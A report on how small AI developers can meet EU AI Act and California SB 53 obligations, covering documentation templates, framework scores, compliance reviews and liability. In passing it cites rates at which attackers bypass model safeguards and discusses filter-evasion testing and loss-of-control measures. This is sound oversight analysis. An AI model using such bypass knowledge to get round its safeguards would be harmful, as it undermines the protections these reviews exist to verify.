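With the starting assumptions, f is 25 ÷ 40, or 62.5%. The share can approach that figure only when writing is almost all of the work. A template therefore helps most when a company is new to regulation and its model is well behind the frontier. A company that already has a report of its own benefits least, because that report is a better starting point than anyone else's template.

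The second row may be the most realistic for now. It assumes that the Framework accounts for 25 of the 40 drafting days and that METR's template cuts those 25 days to eight. The first row saves eight more days, but those savings would have to come from the Model Report, which still lacks a template.

The template saves little money. At the Commission's rate of €40 an hour, an eight-hour day costs €320, so the 25 days saved are worth €8,000. Specialists cost more. At €1,000 a day, the template would save €25,000 and the whole budget for the documents would be €280,000. That is roughly 2% of the $14 million training run estimated earlier, so a company that can pay for the run can usually afford the documents too.

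Time may be harder to find, because a company may have only six weeks, or 30 working days, to produce its first Framework. If one writer needs 25 of those days, the board has a week left to read the draft, argue about the tiers and approve it, compared with more than four weeks if the writer needs eight. A template that saves only 6% of the work could therefore allow the company to meet a deadline it would otherwise miss.

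### The Model Documentation Form

Three official EU forms already use standard questions. The longest is the Code's *Model Documentation Form*. Its recommended answer lengths add up to about 3,000 words, so someone who has the facts could probably complete it in a few days.

According to the text of the Code in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories must document the information covered by the form but may use another format. They must also keep old versions of this documentation for ten years after the model's release and, except in unusual circumstances, answer other companies' requests for necessary further information within 14 days.

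The form also specifies who receives each item, which a small company would otherwise have to work out itself. Companies that build products on the model receive the items meant for them without asking. The AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only if the AI Office requests them, and often at different levels of detail. For Fern-2, the AI Office could learn that training took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while national authorities would see only the order of magnitude and other companies would receive no information about training compute.

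The hardest fields to fill in are those that depend on records. A developer has to report how many days its chips ran and how much energy they used, which it can't easily reconstruct a year later. If it rents its computers and the supplier won't provide the energy data, it may write "N/A" but has to say what information it lacks. Setting up the logs before training would save more time than polishing the answers afterwards.

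Because the completed forms are mostly confidential, outsiders can't easily judge how well companies fill them in.

### The training-content summary

Both the public summary of training content and its format are compulsory. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, including those that release models under open-source licences. Providers must publish the summary by the time they release the model, and they face the usual fines for model providers if they don't comply.

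The form's three parts cover general information, data sources, and how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. Most answers are tick-boxes or short descriptions. For text, the provider chooses less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It must name a public dataset only if the dataset makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training.

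Companies that collected their own data from the web must also list the domains that supplied the most content. Most have to list the top 10%. SMEs list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower:

| Domains used | Ordinary list | SME list |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 1,000 |

This large reduction may save little work, because a script can sort 2 million domains as easily as 20,000. The concession mainly cuts how much an SME has to check and disclose, and it leaves copyright holders with much less information. The template mentions only SMEs, so an SMC would apparently have to publish the longer list. A developer that trained only on ready-made public datasets, such as snapshots of Common Crawl, doesn't have to list any domains.

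Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, tested how well providers complete the form. They broke it into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gave a contact address, and scored each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, giving more weight to the important questions. The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness score measures how easily readers can access and understand the information.

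| Document | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The first four show that organisations far smaller than the leading laboratories can complete an official form well. Microsoft's document had a similar structure but a different title, so Microsoft may not have meant it to be the legal summary. In January 2026 the researchers found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

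Five documents are a small sample, and providers that published early probably already cared about openness. The researchers did not inspect the training data, so a high score does not show that a summary is true. They also did not measure how long the form took to complete.

Blankvoort and colleagues describe mistakes that anyone designing a template can learn from. Hugging Face skipped a field about synthetic data and put the answer in the next one. SpeakLeash sent readers to outside papers instead of describing its datasets in the summary. Microsoft answered a factual question about its data by saying that it follows all relevant laws. The researchers attribute part of the variation to the form's narrative answers. They recommend more structured questions, fuller guidance on each field and a central website for all summaries. A small developer can start from the Apertus summary, which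 they consider a good example.

More companies had published summaries by the time enforcement began in August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where two of the three researchers work, counted 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The group found some of them, including Google's and Anthropic's, only after a long manual search. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists models with missing summaries from Almawave and Black Forest Labs as well as from Google, Amazon and OpenAI, so the gaps were not limited to large companies. Even when a form is compulsory and its questions are simple, companies may not publish it where people can find it.

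### The serious-incident template

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents that involve models with systemic risk. Reporting these incidents is compulsory, but Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes the template as a way to demonstrate compliance, with fields that match Commitment 9 of the Code.

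*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists nine items that a provider has to report. Seven go into the first report, as far as the provider knows them: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response, and the provider's recommendations to the authorities. The other two are a root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, such as earlier near misses.

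One incident can require several reports. Suppose Fernhill discovers a theft of its model's weights and takes ten weeks to resolve it. It sends four reports: the first within five days, updates roughly four and eight weeks later, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. With the template, Fernhill doesn't have to decide what each report should cover while its staff are dealing with the theft. act legal points out that the template would benefit from a clear field showing whether a report is the first, an update or the last, so a company should add one itself.

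Fernhill can fill in the model's name and its own contact details before an incident, but it can write the root-cause analysis only afterward, and may not be able to at all if nobody kept the logs.

### A standard form in banking

US financial privacy notices offer a longer record of what a standard form achieves. Federal law requires banks, credit unions and other financial institutions, including thousands of small ones, to tell customers how they share personal information. In 2009 eight federal agencies published a model form with standard wording and a table of yes-or-no answers. Institutions don't have to use it, but the agencies accept a correctly completed form as meeting the legal requirements for a notice's content.

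*A Large-Scale Evaluation of U.S. Financial Institutions' Standardized Privacy Notices* (Cranor, Leon and Ur, 2016) found that institutions had widely adopted the standardized form. Because the notices shared a layout, software could compare 6,191 of them, which made mistakes much easier to find. Despite using the form, some institutions contradicted themselves, and others did not let customers limit sharing even where the law gave them that right.

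The study did not measure how many hours small banks saved. The banks probably gained more from the form than an AI developer would from a Framework template, because a bank already knows whether it shares customers' data with advertisers, while a developer may need months of testing before it can say whether its model helps with cyberattacks. A bank that uses the form correctly also gets legal certainty, which the EU does not offer to a company that fills in a template based on the Code.

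### Sharing the larger costs

The AI Office may help SMEs and SMCs with outside evaluation and monitoring, but its workload suggests that they shouldn't expect much. In a 2025 staff paper, the European Commission estimated that the Office's new powers would cover at least 230 AI systems, plus up to 100 more inside large online platforms. It planned to add 50 enforcement staff, or one for every five to seven systems, and the Office already has to supervise models as well. Advice is easier to provide on a large scale, and elsewhere the Commission lists templates, guidelines and the AI Act Service Desk, a website that collects official guidance, among its support for companies.

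Shared testing software could save more work. Inspect, which the UK's AI safety institute released as open-source software in 2024, runs a model through a set of tasks, gives it tools and records the results. A small company that uses it doesn't have to build its own testing software. Kapoor and colleagues report that their shared system cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by running many tests at once, and that it removed common programming errors.

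Companies could go further and share the tests. Take the illustrative budget again, and suppose that 60 of the 160 in-house days go on building tests and the other 100 on drawing out the model's abilities and analysing the results. Suppose also that the outside evaluators spend 32 of their 80 days preparing and 48 testing the model. If four companies split the building and preparation equally, each one's costs become:

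| Work | Alone | Shared by four |
|---|---|---|
| Building in-house tests | 60 | 15 |
| Running in-house tests on its own model | 100 | 100 |
| Outside evaluators' preparation | 32 | 8 |
| Outside tests of its own model | 48 | 48 |
| Total | 240 | 171 |

Each company saves 69 days, or about 25% of the original 280. That is nearly three times as much as the template saves, without removing any tests. An evaluator with four customers also depends less on the goodwill of any one of them.

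The companies would still have to agree on what to test, and the table leaves out the time this takes. They would also have to keep the tasks secret, because one leak could force all four to pay for a new set. If the shared test missed a dangerous ability, all four would miss it, so each should keep at least a few tests of its own.

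## Checking a completed template

A company can fill in a template in two weeks without running any tests, and the result may look much like the Framework of a company that spent months on the underlying work. A board member who has to approve the document, or an AI Office official who receives it, needs a way to tell the difference. Comparing it with other companies' published frameworks may not help much, because most of them set a low standard.

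### How twelve published frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study done at the non-profit SaferAI, grades the twelve companies whose policies METR compared. It scores how firmly and in how much detail each company commits itself, whereas METR checked which elements each policy contains.

One assessment of companies' safety frameworks used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into four equally weighted areas. Each criterion has a checklist and seven possible scores. A company gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 25% if it gives sparse details, and 75% if it covers the subject well with minor gaps. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more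 checked all 780 scores for consistency. The published results include the quotations and reasoning behind every score.

| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
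| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that adopted the best clause on each subject from any of the twelve companies. That company would score three times the median.

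Companies do best at explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, and ten of the twelve score at least 50% on this. Some also describe their security well. Amazon scores 74% on security for nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses, while xAI and Naver score zero.

The weakest areas include several that the Code covers. No company scores above 10% for having a process to find kinds of risk it has not already listed, or for setting a measurable target for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get past refusals. The median score for measures against loss of control is 6%. All twelve companies score zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, although the Code keeps evaluators in control of publishing their reports.

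These grades are for documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written. Stelling and colleagues also check only whether a company describes a process, so a capability threshold can score well even if it is far too high. Another grader could rank the companies differently. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at companies' wider safety work, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The paper also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, not version 3, which it released in February 2026. A score of 34% is not a legal failure, because the criteria describe an ideal taken from older industries, not the requirements of the Code.

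### What to copy and what to leave

A developer looking for precedents should choose them clause by clause, because the best clause often comes from a company with a low total score. The study treats five companies as leaders in model capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta), but other companies have the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

| Subject | Where to look | Score |
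|---|---|---|
| How often to evaluate models | Anthropic; Naver | 100%; 90% |
| Bringing out a model's full abilities | OpenAI | 90% |
| Security required at each capability level | G42 | 90% |
| Outside audits of compliance | G42 | 90% |
| Staff reports of breaches | Anthropic; G42 | 90% each |
| Emergency drills | NVIDIA | 75% |
| Ranking risks by likelihood and severity | Cohere | 75% |

Naver and Cohere have two of the three lowest totals. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies further from the frontier can make ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out, which is one reason for caution about such clauses.

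A high-scoring clause can also be unsuitable for a small company. G42 scores 90% for a risk committee of its chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. A forty-person developer has no such officers, and the Code lets an SME or SMC give most of the oversight to one board member.

Governance clauses are the easiest to copy, which makes a total score easy to inflate. Take a company with the median score in all four areas:

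(16 + 17 + 21 + 20) ÷ 4 = 18.5%

If it copied the best governance clause on every subject and changed nothing else, it would score

(16 + 17 + 21 + 75) ÷ 4 ≈ 32%.

The company would be almost level with OpenAI without having run any more tests, so a reviewer should look at the risk analysis before the organisation chart.

A developer who copies from a published framework should also read the previous edition, because the newest text may be weaker. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several of its framework's commitments and dropped its promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also removed specific capability thresholds from the draft, and Grok 4's results in cyber evaluations exceeded those thresholds. The second edition of Google DeepMind's framework set its AI research threshold at substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the pace of 2020–2024.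 The third refers only to "historical rates".

### Third-party compliance reviews

In a third-party compliance review, an outside firm checks whether a company does what its framework commits it to do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. A company could set its tiers so high that no model would reach them and still pass a compliance review. Anthropic and G42 have committed to outside reviews, and Anthropic limits its own to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

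The reviewer begins by listing the commitments in the framework. Many are too general to check, so the company or a hired firm can turn each into an objective and a set of controls. For the objective that a safety case (the argument that a model is acceptably safe) stays accurate after release, Homewood and colleagues suggest controls such as these:

- two team members have the job of monitoring the safety case
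- the company reviews its threat model every quarter
- staff meet to discuss the safety case after each release

The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls, answers yes or no for each, and records any departures or doubts.

The size of the selection matters. Suppose that a company has 60 controls and is ignoring six of them. The chance that a random sample of n controls includes at least one of the six is

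1 − C(54, n) ÷ C(60, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A sample of 10 has a 68% chance of including one, and a sample of 20 has a 92% chance. With so few controls, a small company can check all of them itself before the reviewer arrives.

Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of a review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
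| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and a firm that evaluates AI models | A Big Four firm and several specialists |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, system logs and the models themselves |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
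| Disclosure | A public statement that the review took place | The overall result in public, a summary for key outsiders | A public summary, detailed results for key outsiders |
| If the company has broken its rules | No delay | Delay certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay certain actions until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When convenient | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

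They consider the first two versions within reach of leading companies having their first review. They are less confident about small companies. Some of the cost stays the same however narrow the review is, so a review "may be too costly for smaller AI companies with limited budgets".

The minimalist version is poorly suited to finding copied wording, even though it looks like the natural choice for a small developer. Organisation charts and board minutes can show that the board approved a testing policy, but not that anyone ran the tests. Companies can mix the versions, and a small one should cut back on the reviewer and the publicity before it cuts back on evidence. It could hire one firm, write a short list of controls, and give the firm access to its procedures, its test records and a few members of staff. It could then send the full results to the board and a summary to important customers.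 The company should also decide in advance which failures would delay a release. These should include a missed cyber evaluation but need not include a late changelog.

No single reviewer has all the skills needed. According to Homewood and colleagues, Big Four firms know how to run compliance reviews but know little about frontier AI, and firms such as METR and Apollo Research have the opposite strengths. Specialist AI audit firms have some experience of both but limited security, so a company that uses one should keep its model weights out of the review. A reviewer that depends on the company for other paid work, such as an evaluator that already tests its models, has a reason to be lenient.

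Staff interviews also work less well in a small company. Employees may keep quiet because they fear their managers or because their own pay depends on a release. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys and private interviews, but in a team of four, everyone can guess who made a complaint. The reviewer should rely more on dated records.

The Code doesn't require a small company to pay for any of this. A supervisory board that reviews risk management periodically is enough, and the company already has to list departures from its Framework every year. An internal review by someone who doesn't run the research or the product can serve both purposes. Homewood and colleagues treat internal reviews as a complement to outside ones, since an insider understands the company better but is less independent. A developer with one model and forty staff could reasonably start with an internal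 review every year and an outside one before its first major release.

### Five tests for a reviewer

A board member can learn a lot about a Framework in an afternoon by checking five things:

- **Blanks:** the company has filled every blank with its own answer.
- **Tiers:** two testers with the same results would agree on whether a model has reached each tier.
- **People:** each duty belongs to a named person.
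- **Safeguards:** every safeguard that the company describes in the present tense exists today.
- **Decisions:** some plausible test result would have stopped or delayed a release.

An answer the company has copied is harder to spot than an empty bracket. METR's template is public, so a reviewer can compare it with the company's text in a word processor to see what has changed. Unchanged definitions of the four required risks are harmless. If the tiers are unchanged, the reviewer should ask why their figures suit this company's models, especially since METR doubts that its template is good enough.

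The UK government has recommended defining tiers by "specific, testable observations" on which several people with the same information would agree. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) contrasts this with the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's first framework, which reasonable people could interpret differently. A reviewer can test a tier's wording by giving two engineers the same invented scores and asking each separately whether the model has reached the tier.

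Names can go in an annex so that the company doesn't have to revise the whole Framework when someone leaves. The reviewer should then ask each person named what they did under the Framework in the past month. A founder listed for nine duties has probably not had time for all of them.

The Code allows a Framework to include safeguards the company has planned but not yet introduced. The company should mark these as plans and state what has to happen before it introduces them. For safeguards already in place, the reviewer can ask for a demonstration, such as a blocked account or last week's alerts. Even a working safeguard may be weak. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that skilled attackers who get ten attempts can still bypass models' defences about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of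 the time, so a quick demonstration could miss the weakness.

The last and most revealing test is to take the company's previous release, change the scores, and work through the Framework to see what would have happened. If the company could have gone ahead whatever the scores were, the Framework has no effect on releases. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" are usually the cause, and searching for "may" will find most of them. The reviewer should also identify anyone who can override the rules. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks".

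### A weak clause and a sound one

Both of these clauses are invented. The first could appear in almost any company's framework:

> Advanced models may pose serious cyber risks. If a model gives malicious actors meaningful uplift, we may consider appropriate mitigations, including robust monitoring. Our leadership team will decide whether deployment remains appropriate.

Fernhill, the invented developer from earlier sections, might write this instead:

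> Before each release, the head of evaluations estimates the length of hacking task that the model completes half the time. If the upper end of the estimate passes four hours, we do not release the model until outside testers have made 200 attempts to get past our filter and succeeded no more than ten times. The board member for risk oversight must sign the decision, and the chief executive cannot overrule it. We already check identities and log requests. Nobody watches alerts at night, and we will not release a model past the four-hour limit until somebody does. Annex A names the people in these posts.

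| Test | First clause | Fernhill's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks | None left, but nothing in it is specific to the company | Limits, posts and a known gap in staffing |
| Tiers | "Meaningful uplift" has no score | Four hours, measured at the upper end of the estimate |
| People | "Leadership team" | Two posts, with names in an annex |
| Safeguards | Unclear whether any monitoring exists | Existing and missing safeguards listed separately |
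| Decisions | No result would require a delay | An upper estimate of 4.1 hours would have delayed the release |

Fernhill's latest model, Fern-2, had an upper estimate of 3.7 hours, so the company could release it without the extra conditions. That estimate was close enough to the limit to show that the clause could matter.

The clause passes all five tests but may still be inadequate. A filter that fails on 5% of attempts will probably let a persistent attacker through eventually, so Fernhill would also need to suspend suspicious accounts. The AI Office could fairly ask how quickly it does so, a discussion that is possible only because the clause contains a number.

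### Box-ticking

Critics of safety frameworks worry that companies will produce the right paperwork without changing what they do. Homewood and colleagues warn that if commitments are vague enough to cover almost any behaviour, reviews of them could become "mere box-ticking exercises". A template could easily make this worse, because a company can adopt a sentence without discussing what it means. Yes-or-no controls have the same weakness, since a company can truthfully say it has two safety-case monitors even if neither has opened the safety case since the release.

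The main fault is vague wording, though, and the twelve companies wrote plenty of it without a common template. Pistillo, who works at the evaluation firm Apollo Research, is among those who find existing frameworks too loose, and he proposes more standardisation. He wants standards bodies to agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. Companies would then test for the same skills, and outsiders could compare the results. A good template would do something similar on a smaller scale by leaving a space for a number where a company might otherwise write an adjective.

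Box-ticking is also less of a problem when the reader knows what the document is for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish frameworks that help a company learn from frameworks that let outsiders hold it to account. Flexible wording may suit a company that is still learning, but one that has to satisfy the Code or the US laws needs firmer wording, because they use frameworks for accountability. Although a template can't force anyone to carry out a test, it can help a reviewer who asks for the record see that the test is missing.

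### State of the art

The Code calls for a state-of-the-art Framework that goes beyond best practice. A template that every company can copy is at most common practice, so a company that relied on one would seem to fall short by definition. METR does not claim that relying on its own template would be enough.

The objection is correct about a template that a company signs unchanged. It is weaker against one used as a first draft, though how much weaker depends on the subject. In governance, where the best clauses together score 75%, Stelling and colleagues think that good methods exist and most companies haven't adopted them. A small developer can copy those methods, scaled down to its size, and be ahead of most of the industry. In risk analysis, where the best clauses together reach only 39%, the methods may not exist yet. If so, no template could supply them, and larger competitors don't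 have them either. The developer has to choose a method itself and justify the choice.

Standard text also goes out of date. CSET calls the safety chapter a "minimum standard of practice", but that minimum can rise as the industry's methods improve. A clause that was adequate in 2025 may no longer be adequate, just as early-2024 benchmark scores no longer separate weak models from strong ones. The annual review is the natural time to check for outdated clauses.

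None of this establishes how far beyond best practice a company must go. The AI Office will have to decide that case by case.

### Liability for a copied promise

A company that publishes a promise and breaks it may be worse off than one that promised nothing. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*, 2025). Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

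A large developer that copies a promise of monthly security tests but runs only two in a year has missed ten. If a court treated each missed test as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $10 million. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation, and the amount depends on severity, so a real penalty could be far lower.

Small developers do not face this penalty, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, including smaller ones, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. But the penalty clause sets no fine for a small developer that breaks the ban. Fernhill's models are below the compute threshold, so the law does not apply to Fernhill.

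A developer that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP and passes $500 million in revenue becomes a large developer the following year, and any careless promises still in its framework become enforceable. Separately, Homewood and colleagues warn that if a review shows a company knew about a possible harm and did nothing, the findings "may establish negligence in subsequent legal proceedings".

Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can create liability, but reply that "this exposure reflects the accountability that Frameworks are intended to provide". That is a fair answer for a promise the company chose to make, but less satisfying for one that came with the template and that nobody noticed. Changing every "will" to "may", as a lawyer might want to do, would make the Framework fail the test of whether it could stop a release. A better solution is to make fewer promises and keep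 them firm, for example by promising two security tests a year if that is what the company can afford.

### Company size and dangerous models

Supporters of lighter rules for small companies have influenced the law in both Europe and the United States. Samwald and colleagues wrote in the Code that simplified compliance for SMEs and SMCs "should be possible". The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors, and Anthropic as a supporter. All four backed a law that requires a framework only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The practical argument for lighter rules is that fixed requirements take up a much larger share of a small company's money and management time.

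The objection is that a model's danger does not depend on its developer's size. Pistillo notes that some capabilities are becoming cheaper to produce, so more companies can reach the frontier. His example is DeepSeek-V3, which reportedly beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several benchmarks after a training run costing about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments, but many start-ups could afford it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a small company can also start with a strong model that someone else paid to train.

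In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, arguing that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. He was writing about the size of models, not companies, and a year later he signed SB 53, which includes a revenue threshold.

The Code largely avoids the problem by giving different kinds of relief for different reasons. A small company gets simpler governance and a shorter Model Report, but it still has to assess and reduce every systemic risk. Relief from outside testing depends mainly on how the model compares with an accepted one, whatever the developer's size. This division is sensible because a company of 40 people can't staff an audit department, and one board member can oversee it well enough. But if its model can help someone attack a power grid, the model needs the same tests as one from a company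 of 4,000. The weak point is the AI Office's offer to help small companies with outside evaluation, because a company that asked for help and didn't get it might use that as an excuse to skip the evaluation.

The objection applies more strongly to the US laws. A start-up with little revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP can be at the frontier, yet it only has to give California a short transparency report and incident reports. California can correct this, but slowly. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definition of a large frontier developer, but they take effect only if the Legislature adopts them. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change the definition directly.
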